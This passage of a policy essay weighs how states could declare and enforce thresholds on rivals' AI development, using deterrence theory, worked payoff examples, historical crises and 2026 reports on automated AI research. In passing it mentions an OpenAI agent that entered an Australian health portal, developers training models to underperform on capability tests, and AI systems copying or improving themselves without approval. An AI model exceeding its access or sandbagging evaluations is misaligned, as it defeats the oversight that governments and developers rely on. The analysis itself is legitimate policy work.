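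Syria's use of chlorine is the clearest example here of an actor shifting its efforts to something a rule did not cover. Iran is a more doubtful example. In 2013 it was adding centrifuges and building a reactor that could have produced plutonium, but both efforts had begun before Netanyahu's speech. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent years later, after the 2015 agreement had broken down. The cyber evidence is modest. In February 2022 the FBI said that some gangs had moved from the largest companies to medium-sized ones to attract less scrutiny, but it linked the change to American operations against the gangs rather than to Biden's list.

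AI companies could shift their effort faster than either government did. If a state limited the computing power used to train a model, a company could still build a more capable system by improving its algorithms or letting the finished model reason for longer on each problem. Companies already do both for profit, so a foreign government could not easily tell evasion from ordinary business. Adding limits on other measures would close some of these gaps, but each new limit would give an innocent company another way to exceed one by accident.

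Attribution, or working out who is responsible, mattered most in the cyber cases. Nobody doubted who owned Natanz, although hidden plants were harder to find. In Syria, Assad blamed the rebels for the 2013 attack, but the American government published its case against him within nine days, and politics held up the strikes more than doubt about the culprit did. A large AI data centre is more like Natanz than like a ransomware gang, because it has an address and an owner. It is harder to establish what its computers are doing and whether the government knows.

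Biden held Russia responsible for criminal gangs it had not sponsored. A state could likewise hold a rival government responsible for that country's AI companies, which are much easier to find and regulate than criminals. This would give the government a reason to supervise them, but the government could also be punished for something it had not yet discovered, as with the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian health portal.

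Attribution also affects what a rival learns from the response. If a training run fails and nobody claims responsibility, the rival may never realise that it crossed a threshold. If it does suspect sabotage, it may push its programme further, as Iran did after the explosion at Natanz.

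## Explicit thresholds or deliberate ambiguity

Netanyahu gave Iran a numerical threshold, and Iran planned around it. NATO has not set one for cyberattacks, so hackers have to guess what would trigger a response. A government declaring an AI threshold would have to decide how clear to be about both the act that triggers a response and the response itself.

### Clear demands and vague consequences

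People tend to call any vagueness strategic ambiguity, which hides the difference between a vague trigger and a vague response. President Bush's 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein listed the forbidden acts but left the punishment open. MAIM comes close to the reverse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the response in some detail, as a ladder of escalating sabotage that rivals should know in advance. But their trigger is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and a nervous government could interpret any ambitious AI company's business plan as such a bid.

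A threat can also be explicit without being precise. A president who announces on television that he will not tolerate destabilizing AI projects has made an explicit threat, but his rival still doesn't know which projects to avoid.

Bruno Tertrais, the French strategist who disputed Sagan's commitment trap, advises governments not to be vague about the trigger and the response at once. Dan Altman, an American political scientist, used declassified records to study eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that governments often do best with a clear demand and a vague consequence. A rival has to understand a demand to comply with it, but can fear a punishment that nobody has described. Altman finds some support in data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. Governments were specific about their demands in 74 percent of threats and about the consequences in 47 percent,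 and the threats with specific demands succeeded more often. However, governments may be more specific when they want something small, which would make specific demands look more effective than they are.

Vagueness about the response leaves a leader freer to choose a mild one, which eases the commitment trap. But a rival may imagine something milder than the declaring state has in mind, or fail to recognise the response when it comes.

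Clear triggers have a different drawback, because they also show rivals what they don't cover. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June, though historians dispute how much the speech mattered. The title *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) expresses the same worry about Iran's nuclear programme.

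### A line the rival cannot see

A hypothetical example shows what a state gains and loses by hiding the line that would trigger a strike. Suppose each step of a rival's AI project is worth 1 to the rival. If the project crosses the line, the state strikes, and the rival loses everything it has gained plus another 4. If the rival knows the line is at step 5, it stops just short of it and keeps nearly 5, and the state does not strike.

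Now suppose the rival knows only that the line lies somewhere from 0 to 10, with every position equally likely. The average position is still 5. After *k* steps the chance that the rival has crossed the line is *k*/10, so its expected payoff is

(1 − *k*/10)*k* − 4(*k*/10) = 0.6*k* − 0.1*k*².

This is highest at *k* = 3, where it equals 0.9. The vague threat makes the rival stop two steps earlier, but it also creates a 30 percent chance of a strike along the way.

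A heavier penalty reduces both the rival's progress and the risk. If the extra loss is 8 instead of 4, the rival takes one step, and if it is 10 or more, the rival does not start. But the rival may doubt that anyone would carry out such a heavy threat.

A firm line at step 3 would bring the same restraint with no risk of conflict if the rival believed it. The best argument for a vague line is that the rival might not. A firm line commits the state to strike every time the rival goes even slightly past step 3, perhaps over an advance that is hardly worth a war. With a vague line, the state only has to convince the rival that it might strike.

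Narrowing the range can remove the risk of a strike. If the rival believes the line is somewhere between 3 and 7, it stops at 3 and no strike follows. Step 4 would carry a one in four chance of losing 7 and a three in four chance of gaining 1, so the risk outweighs the gain. Under the wider range the rival also stopped at 3, but it had risked a strike from its first step. A vague threat is therefore much safer when it comes with a believable promise to permit some activity.

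| What the rival believes about the line | Where it stops | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 5 | Just short of 5 | None |
| Somewhere from 3 to 7 | 3 | None |
| Somewhere from 0 to 10 | 3 | 30% |
| From 0 to 10, and the extra loss is 10 | 0 | None |
| From 0 to 10, and half of all crossings go unnoticed | 8 | 40% |

Except in the last row, the example assumes that the state notices every crossing and always strikes. It also assumes that the strike works, that the rival cares only about its average payoff, and that the rival loses nothing by standing still. A more cautious rival would stop sooner. If each step were worth 2, perhaps because the rival feared losing a race, it would continue to step 4 and accept a 40 percent chance of a strike.

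Real monitoring would be much worse than this, and poor intelligence weakens a vague threshold more than a clear one. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers distinguishes two errors, missing an important advance and mistaking normal activity for a threat. If the state misses half of all crossings and never catches them later, the expected payoff under the widest range becomes 0.8*k* − 0.05*k*², and the rival continues to step 8. A known line at step 5 still deters the rival at the same miss rate. If the project ends at step 10, a rival that ignores the line and finishes can expect 3, less than the 5 or so it gets by stopping.

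False alarms increase the risk of conflict without making the rival show more restraint. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the state will strike a rival that has not crossed the line, no matter how far the rival's project has advanced. Under the widest range, the rival still stops at 3 because stopping earlier would not protect it from a false alarm, and the total chance of a strike rises to 37 percent.

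Measurement error can also make an exact line vague. If the state declares a line at 5 but may misjudge the rival's progress by up to two steps in either direction, the rival in effect faces a line somewhere between 3 and 7. The rival will stop at 3 if it knows how large the errors can be and how far its own project has got, but an AI laboratory may know neither.

### When the rival is the ambiguous one

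A rival can also be vague about what it has built. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may secretly have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The ambiguity in their model is about the weaker state's arsenal, not the stronger state's threshold as in the example above.

The big power's leader may be a dove who does not want to attack, a hawk who does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems weak enough. The small power does not know which type it faces. It decides whether to invest in weapons, which may or may not work, and then whether to let inspectors in. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists. An ordinary leader who has weapons may therefore hide them for fear that the big power will think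 he is crazy.

If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed small power can expect an attack from any opportunist, so in the cases that interest Baliga and Sjöström it always tries to arm. If nobody inspects, some opportunists hold back because they can't tell what they would be attacking. Baliga and Sjöström call this deterrence by doubt, and it partly replaces the weapons. The ordinary small power then has reason to invest only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above

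*k*/(*σγ*),

where *k* is now the cost of the programme, *σ* is the chance that it succeeds and *γ* is how much the weapons would be worth to the small power in a war. If the programme costs 3, succeeds half the time and would be worth 10, the small power arms when it puts the chance of an attack above 60 percent.

Ambiguity has a drawback here too, because some opportunists attack a small power that turns out to be armed. Whether the benefits outweigh this drawback depends on the cost of weapons. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and the opportunists would rather have inspections. If they are very expensive, it won't arm even with inspectors in the country. At some costs in between, doves, hawks and opportunists all do better by leaving the small power's arsenal in doubt.

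Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power speak first. Opportunists benefit most from information, so some of them send a tough message demanding inspections, and the small power responds by arming. Doves send a conciliatory message, and so do hawks, who intend to attack and would prefer an unarmed victim. The conciliatory message therefore reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

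In the model, the tough message, a demand for inspections, always increases the risk that the other side arms. This is a concern for MAIM, which is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage. The comparison is imperfect, because the small power in the model fears attack if it is too weak, whereas a country under MAIM would fear attack if its AI became too capable. A finished weapon also protects its owner, while a half-finished AI project is mainly a target. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a state partway through a weapons programme may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack, but they leave that case, the most important one for AI, for later work.

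### Taiwan

The United States has been deliberately ambiguous about Taiwan for most of the past seventy years. In March 1955 China was threatening Quemoy and Matsu, two Nationalist-held island groups close to the mainland, and the State Department wanted President Eisenhower to avoid the subject at a press conference. Eisenhower recalled telling his press secretary not to worry, because he would "just confuse them" if the question came up.

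An opinion article in The Hill credits Eisenhower's vagueness with deterring Mao from invading Taiwan and Khrushchev from strangling West Berlin. Eisenhower did not specify which acts would bring which responses, and he did not rule out nuclear weapons. The article gives him a little too much credit on Taiwan. China did not invade the main island, but it captured the small Yijiangshan islands in January 1955, and the Nationalists abandoned the nearby Dachen islands the next month with the American navy's help.

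The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is still the basis of American policy. It states that the United States would view with grave concern any effort to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, but it does not promise to fight. An unconditional guarantee might encourage Taiwan to declare independence, which Washington has also wanted to discourage. An AI threshold between two rivals would usually involve no third party to restrain, so one of the better reasons for ambiguity over Taiwan would not apply.

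Ambiguity has proved hard to maintain. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said that US policy had not changed. China has a vague threshold of its own. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if any one of several conditions is met. One is that the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted, and Beijing would decide whether they are.

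China has not invaded Taiwan, but this may be due as much to the difficulty of landing an army there as to American policy. Smaller moves have been harder to deter. Military aircraft from both sides mostly respected an unofficial median line down the Taiwan Strait until August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Chinese aircraft have crossed the line routinely since then, and no single flight has been serious enough to justify a war.

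MIRI identifies the implied American threshold as the start of a large-scale attack on Taiwan. Washington can leave this threshold unstated because everybody would recognise an invasion fleet crossing 130 kilometres of sea. AI development has no such natural marker, which is the main complaint of MAIM's critics.

### Whether MAIM needs a precise line

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney ask what level of AI development China would treat as too much if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity because neither could tell when the critical moment had come.

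Delaney thinks the danger depends on the gap between American and Chinese capabilities rather than on either country reaching superintelligence. If so, no fixed threshold can stay right for long, because the same Chinese model might be harmless while American laboratories are ahead but alarming a year later if they have fallen behind.

The critics agree that there is no clear line, but they disagree about how much this matters. Mazarr expects progress to be so gradual that a government could miss several steps without disaster. Abecassis, in the MIRI analysis, fears that the last steps could come too fast for anyone to respond, which would make the lack of a clear threshold a far more serious defect.

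Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, and that a precise line is only one way to do that. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that courts enforce laws containing words like "reasonable", while tax law, which tries to avoid such words, is especially fragile.

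The cyber example supports them only for the most severe attacks. A national blackout would be as unmistakable as an invasion fleet, but lesser attacks have continued for years. World Politics Review's *U.S. Failure to Clarify Interests in Cyberspace Weakens Deterrence* recounts that Keith Alexander, who had recently stepped down as head of US Cyber Command, complained to senators that the country had no threshold for responding. He feared that Americans would discover what was unacceptable only after it had happened.

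The comparison with law is weaker still. A legal term like "reasonable" works because a judge whom both sides must obey decides what it means, and lawyers can study a long record of earlier decisions. Two rival governments have no such judge. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, early acts of escalation can themselves show that someone has crossed a line. Acts of sabotage would then serve as the precedents, but a state that is sabotaged may not realise that it is being punished for crossing a line.

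The strongest argument for a vague threshold is that continuing dialogue can make it more precise. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford's article, proposed official talks and informal meetings of experts for this purpose. The United States and China now have an AI dialogue in which they could try this, but they have not yet defined even their "minimum guardrails".

### Three wordings against salami tactics

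Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of deterrence theory, illustrated salami tactics with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before, and soon he is wading. *Salami Tactics* (2021) gives China's growing control of the South China Sea as an example among states. The American Interest's *Salami Slicing and Deterrence* (2014) describes how Russia sent unmarked soldiers into Ukraine, where it was uncertain whether they had crossed any tripwire.

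States use salami tactics less often than the metaphor suggests. Altman found only a few peacetime cases since 1918 in which a state repeatedly took territory from another in this way. But a state has to decide to take territory, whereas an AI company advances a little with every product, whether or not its government is trying to test a rival's threshold.

A state that ignores each small advance also gives its rival more reason to think the threat is a bluff. In the worked example, suppose the line could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the rival thinks there is an even chance that the whole threat is a bluff. This has the same effect as the state missing half of all crossings, so the rival plans to take eight steps. If it takes all eight unpunished, it should put the chance of a bluff at 83 percent.

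Dialogue would have to prevent this kind of drift, and its success would depend on how the threshold is worded. Altman and the political scientist Nicholas Miller, writing about nuclear programmes, say a rival can exploit a line that is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify.

Suppose a declaration forbids any training run of more than 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a precise but somewhat arbitrary limit. A laboratory could stop at 90 percent of the limit, release the model and later resume training it as a new project. Counting all the computing power that ever went into a model would close that gap, but better algorithms are harder to address. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run just under the limit achieves what would once have taken eight times as much. A rival could then gain the capabilities the limit was meant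 to prevent without ever exceeding it. Lowering the limit would mean telling the rival to stop something it already does, which is compellence rather than deterrence.

A declaration based on capability might forbid any model that can do AI research as well as the best human scientists. This is closer to what governments fear, but a model could match the scientists at fixing code one year, at designing experiments the next and at choosing research questions after that, and the two governments might argue at each stage about whether it had reached the threshold. They could agree on a test in advance, but the developer could train its model to do badly on the test, or improve the model afterwards. The developer might also cross the threshold by accident.

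Hendrycks and Khoja's own example is based on an activity, a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation fully autonomously. The words "huge" and "fully" leave room for a rival to approach the threshold in small steps. A laboratory could have people approve every experiment in January, one in ten by June and one in a thousand by December, and insist throughout that its research was not fully autonomous. Dialogue could help more here than with the other wordings because officials can describe procedures and argue about details such as what counts as approval. An employee who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and two governments might well agree that this is not supervision. They would still need inspectors or spies to check what happens inside the laboratory.

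Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence can work without an exact line. Their reply is weaker against slicing, because talks can clarify a vague threshold only if they keep up with the laboratories. A government might do better to be exact at both ends and vague in the middle. It could promise to leave alone any laboratory where people review each experiment properly, warn that it will act if a laboratory goes thirty days without anyone reviewing its experiments, and say that anything in between may bring a response. As in the worked example, a rival would then know where it was safe to stop. The declaring state would have to respond to some slices, though not all, or the rival would begin to treat the whole middle range as permitted.

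## Public declarations or private warnings

Once a government has settled on the wording of a threshold, it has to decide whether to announce it publicly or deliver it privately. The president could read the text on television, or an ambassador could hand it over in a closed room. The rival's leaders might take the televised version more seriously, even though the words are the same, because a leader who made the warning publicly would have to justify backing down to the whole country.

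### How an audience makes a threat believable

Audience costs are the domestic political damage leaders suffer when they make a threat and then back down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a public contest in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down does more damage the longer the contest lasts, so leaders who keep escalating reveal how much they care about the outcome. But after enough escalation, even a leader who never wanted to fight may prefer war to the humiliation of backing down. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, so a democracy's threats should be more believable than an autocracy's.

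Suppose disabling a rival's data centre would leave a president 30 points worse off, mostly because of the risk of retaliation. Backing down would leave her 5 points worse off if she had made the threat privately and 40 if she had made it publicly. If the rival ignores her threat, she will therefore back down from a private one but carry out a public one. A rival that knows these numbers will respect only the public threat.

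Publicity can also help a rival judge which kind of leader it faces. A president who would lose 60 by acting would back down even from a public threat, so she has good reason not to make one. The drawback is the commitment trap. If the rival mistakenly ignores the first president's public threat, she has to attack a data centre that she would otherwise have left alone.

Fearon (1997) later distinguished tying hands from sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader ties her hands when she raises the penalty for backing down later, as a public threat does. She sinks costs when she spends something now that she can't recover, for instance by mobilising troops. If the president spent 20 on preparations, she would still face the same choice between losing 30 and losing 5. But the rival might conclude that only someone who cared a great deal would have spent so much.

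Sunk costs are hard to use as a signal when a state is threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Satellites can show the rival that troops are massing at a border, but a cyber unit that has found a way into the rival's data centre would have to reveal it to send a signal, and the rival would then close it.

### What the rival loses by giving in

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which both leaders answer to a domestic public, and found that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. The target believes the private threat less, but can give in without its own citizens finding out.

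Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if a tribunal failed to settle the border, he would draw it himself. The British member of the tribunal sided with the Americans, and Britain avoided appearing to yield to a threat.

Adding the rival's side turns the president's threat into a similar example. The rival's leader would lose 20 by stopping the project quietly, but 45 by stopping after a televised threat, because his citizens would see him obey a foreigner. He values the data centre at 40. He doesn't know how much the president would lose by acting, and he puts the chance that she would carry out a private threat at 60 percent.

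| | Private threat | Public threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack, as he sees it | 60% | 100% |
| Expected loss if he continues | 24 | 40 |
| Loss if he stops | 20 | 45 |
| What he does | Stops | Continues |

A public threat is more believable than a private one but can still fail, and it fails more often when the rival's retreat would be visible. A government that has already announced a national programme of automated AI research can hardly cancel it unnoticed, whereas one that has not begun can say it never meant to. Publicity therefore does less harm to deterrence (keeping a rival from starting) than to compellence (making it stop). A state that does not know whether its rival has started has a reason to warn it privately first.

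### The missiles in Turkey

President Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis by publicly promising not to invade Cuba and privately promising, through his brother Robert, to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Kennedy was willing to trade the missiles but did not want his allies to see him as an unreliable protector. The promise not to invade Cuba did not carry that risk.

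Moscow had nearly spoiled the trade by proposing it in public. Khrushchev's assistant Oleg Troyanovsky later said that nobody in Moscow had thought a public proposal would make things harder for the White House.

*Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) offers an explanation for why Khrushchev accepted a promise that hardly anyone else knew about. A leader who faces strong opposition at home and secretly reassures an enemy gives that enemy something damaging to reveal. The paper's own cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and the Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accord, but Robert Kennedy saw the same danger during the missile negotiations. When the Soviet ambassador brought him a letter that put the missile trade in writing, he returned it, saying it might surface one day and ruin his career. The missiles were gone by the end of April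 1963.

Secrecy served Khrushchev less well because he could not point to the concession when people said he had lost. For years, most Americans believed that he had simply backed down.

Yarhi-Milo's argument works better for assurances than for threats. If Washington secretly promised to leave Chinese data centres alone, Beijing could embarrass the president by publishing the promise. But if Washington secretly threatened to disable a data centre where AI systems worked unsupervised, and then did not follow through, Beijing could embarrass the president only by admitting what the data centre was doing.

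A private threat can still be informative. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threatening another state can damage the whole relationship. A government that is not very determined therefore has a reason not to make threats, even in private. This should apply to the United States and China, which have a lot of trade to lose.

### Do voters punish a bluff?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that leaders face audience costs, meaning domestic disapproval for making a threat and then failing to act. In survey experiments, he asked people to judge a hypothetical leader who failed to act, and varied whether the leader had first made a threat. Audience costs appeared under a wide range of conditions. People who disapproved of the empty threats complained of inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

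Presidents may have less control over these costs than Fearon's model implies. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* notes that Tomz found larger costs when a leader backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a show of force beforehand increased them. But party loyalty does not seem to remove these costs. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats.

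A survey draws the respondent's attention to the broken promise, which news coverage of a real crisis may not do. Snyder and Borghard therefore reviewed the histories of crises since 1945, including 54 that involved the United States, picked the four that looked most favourable to the theory, and found hardly any audience costs.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest case. Egypt had nationalised the canal, and Britain and France gave it twelve hours to accept their troops along it. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within a week under American financial pressure. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had failed to carry out an unmistakable ultimatum, yet a few days later 53 percent of Britons approved of his handling of the situation. In December, 53 percent thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34 percent wanted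 the operation to continue. In September, before the ultimatum, 49 percent had disapproved of the idea of military action and 34 percent had approved. Eden soon resigned because of ill health, but his party increased its majority at the next election.

Americans did punish President Carter for the Iran hostage crisis. But 60 percent of them already wanted stronger action in March 1980, before he threatened military force in April, so they were probably punishing his policy rather than a failure to do what he said. The crisis also offers some evidence on private warnings. Early on, Carter warned Iran, sometimes privately, not to harm the hostages or put them on trial, and those warnings seem to have worked. His public threat in April did not get the hostages released. Snyder and Borghard attribute the difference to his demands, because leaving the hostages unharmed was much easier for Iran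 than releasing them.

Publicity did a different kind of damage in India's border dispute with China. In September 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his diplomatic correspondence with Beijing, and Indians learned of the dispute for the first time and were furious. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave China the territory, and the two countries went to war in 1962. Snyder and Borghard do not count this as a case of audience costs, because Indians were angry at China's conduct and Nehru was a hawk anyway. That is a fair reading, but a government that publishes an AI threshold could still face similar public pressure. Few voters now have strong views on whether a foreign laboratory's experiments need human approval, and a presidential speech could create them.

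Fearon's defenders reply that sensible leaders avoid bluffs that could badly damage them, so historians see only the less risky ones. This is plausible, though it makes the theory hard to test. Snyder and Borghard also doubt that the targets of threats think about audience costs at all, and Khrushchev apparently didn't. A later experiment with 1,404 Americans found that ordinary people in a threatened country do recognise that the other side's leader would suffer for backing down, but ordinary people don't decide how their country responds.

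The figure of 40 in the example is probably too high for most real threats. If the president lost 20 by backing down in public, she would back down, and making the threat public would have gained her nothing.

Leaders may not find public statements informative. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) statistically analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union was trying to push the Western powers out of the city. Private Soviet statements changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, because the public ones contained so much noise. Material actions had a greater effect than either. The study covers one crisis and one government's perceptions, but a Chinese leader who follows American politics through speeches, interviews and social media posts must face the same kind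 of noise.

### Chinese audiences

Chinese citizens also dislike empty threats, although Fearon's model gives the advantage to democracies. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China, one with a hypothetical dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Later experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults also found substantial disapproval of empty threats, mainly among people worried about China's reputation abroad.

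*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) used a 2015 survey about a hypothetical conflict with Japan to test how Chinese leaders could calm the public when backing down. They could do so by promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the harm a war would do to the economy. American military threats risked making the public more hostile and a retreat harder, which is the danger Kurizaki's model describes.

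The Chinese government sometimes benefits from making public anger look uncontrollable. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says nationalism at home limits its room for compromise, even though it has extensive means to control public opinion. Its record suggests it has more room to compromise than it admits. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, none of China's foreign policy crises since a clash with Vietnam in 1988 has become a war, partly because China tends to back off when it meets strong resistance.

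If these findings carry over to AI, an explicit public threat against an American laboratory would put some pressure on Beijing to follow through, and a vague one would put almost none. But the experiments used territorial disputes, which stir older feelings than AI does, so people might not much mind if their government overlooked a training run.

Audience costs also depend on voters knowing that the leader failed to act, and voters can see an invasion but not the inside of a data centre. Unless somebody leaked the evidence, a president could quietly decide that her rival had not crossed the line. Even after a leak, she could say that new intelligence had changed her assessment. In an American survey experiment that Snyder and Borghard describe, explanations of this kind dramatically reduced audience costs. A public declaration would therefore probably constrain a leader less over AI than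 over territory.

### Who else is listening

Allies would want to know whether the threshold applied to them and whether the data centres on their territory had become targets. They might also ask why nobody had consulted them.

One advantage of a public threshold is that AI companies would know where it was. Under the invented Chinese note, the American government would have to pass the thirty-day limit to every laboratory that might exceed it, possibly in classified briefings that most of the engineers could not attend. A laboratory that was not told could exceed the limit without knowing it existed. If the limit were public, employees could also recognise and report violations, which would improve the declaring state's chance of detecting them.

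A public threat could make a forbidden project more expensive even if the rival's government dismissed it. Investors would respond before any government did. If the owners of a $10 billion data centre came to believe they had a 2 percent chance each year of losing it to a foreign attack, their expected loss would be $200 million a year. Insurers commonly exclude acts of war, so the company would probably have to bear that loss itself. Lenders might ask for higher interest or for a promise to stay below the threshold.

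The company could also ask its government for air defences, spread the work over several sites, or move it to a country that the declaring state would hesitate to attack. It could even use the threat in its marketing, since a superpower's threat to destroy a product suggests that the product is powerful. Competitors would be tempted to accuse one another of violations, and a foreign government might find it hard to tell an honest whistleblower from a jealous rival.

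A public threat also shows other governments that a technique is valuable. If Washington announced that it would use force to prevent fully automated AI research, countries that had thought its potential exaggerated would have to reconsider. Silence can have the same effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

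The detail in a declaration may also expose spies. A government that threatens to act after exactly thirty days without human approval implies that it can track those days, and the laboratory will start looking for the person supplying the information. Warning the rival privately does little to help, because the rival is the party from which the government most needs to hide its sources.

### Letters, hotlines, spies and experts

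A letter from one leader to another makes clear who is speaking, which matters when officials contradict one another in public. It works well for stating the threat and the assurance, but either side can publish it, as the White House did with Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein.

Military hotlines are meant for emergencies, and a rival may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. The officers on a hotline would also know far more about missiles than about AI research. States should not use hotlines to declare a threshold for the first time, because a rival that first hears of it during a crisis may take it for an ultimatum. The new US–China incident channel would be better for asking what had happened in an AI laboratory.

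Intelligence services can discuss evidence that a president would be unlikely to put in a letter. In November 2022 William Burns, the director of the CIA, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Such meetings are easy to deny, which helps a rival that wants to yield quietly. But the state making the threat can also disown it more easily, so the messenger has to be someone who plainly speaks for the leader.

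Experts in unofficial talks have no authority to make a threat, but they can work out what its words would mean. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Governments could adopt language like this without appearing to have given in to each other. But experts may overstate how much their governments agree with them, and a government that later drafts a threshold would need to confirm the meaning officially.

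### A public principle with private detail

A state can also make part of a declaration in public and the rest in private. In September 2022, amid fears that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan said on television that doing so would have catastrophic consequences for Russia. He added that Washington had privately told Moscow in more detail what they would be. Biden had done something similar with cyberattacks when he gave Putin a list in Geneva and then told reporters about it.

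The president might say publicly that the United States will not accept AI research beyond human control, and send Beijing a private letter with the thirty-day limit, the response and the assurance. Allies and companies would know roughly where the threshold was, and China could comply with the details without anyone seeing it obey. But the president would give up most of the binding effect of publicity, because voters can't easily accuse her of breaking a promise whose terms they have never read.

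She could try to recover some of it by warning that she will publish the letter if China ignores it. Whether this works depends on how much China's leader would lose by yielding in public. In the earlier example, he would lose 45 by yielding and 40 by being attacked, so he would continue even after publication. The president would then have to act and lose 30, whereas she would lose only 5 by privately dropping the matter instead of publishing. If he knows this, he will ignore the letter.

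If the rival leader would lose only 35 by yielding in public, he would stop once the leader warning him published her threat. She would then lose nothing by publishing, so he should believe that she will do it, and he would rather stop while the warning is still private and lose 20. A private warning backed by a threat to publish can therefore work against a rival who would find a public retreat painful but still better than an attack. It is least useful against a leader who has already told his own people that he will never stop.

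## When a state's own laboratories approach its declared threshold

If the president sent Beijing a private letter setting a thirty-day limit on AI research conducted without human approval, Chinese officials would probably ask first whether the limit also applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it did, the president would be restricting American companies, which are ahead of China's and likely to reach the limit sooner. If it did not, China would read the letter as a demand to stay behind.

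A state that calls an activity intolerable abroad faces a self-binding problem, because it gives its rivals a standard to apply to its own laboratories. Although most governments believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, it could largely ignore this problem when it drew its red line for Iran, because Iran had no comparable means of enforcing the same line against Israel. The United States could not ignore it as easily, since China could plausibly sabotage an American data centre.

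### How close the laboratories are

How soon the problem arises depends on where the state puts the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's AI agents overtook its researchers in total working hours only that summer. But people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

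The November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

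Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. In an experiment published in April, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

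Eight hundred hours is just over 33 days. The agents worked in parallel, so fewer calendar days passed, and they were not building their own successor. But a thirty-day limit would have to specify whether it counts calendar days or days of machine work. Otherwise, a suspicious government might treat a short experiment as a violation.

| What a declaration might forbid | Where American laboratories stood |
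|---|---|
| AI writes most of a laboratory's code | Anthropic had passed this by May 2026 |
| AI agents work more hours than researchers do | OpenAI had passed this by August 2026 |
| AI completes half of all two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | OpenAI was at 46 percent in October 2026 |
| AI sets its own research questions | OpenAI aims for this by March 2028 |
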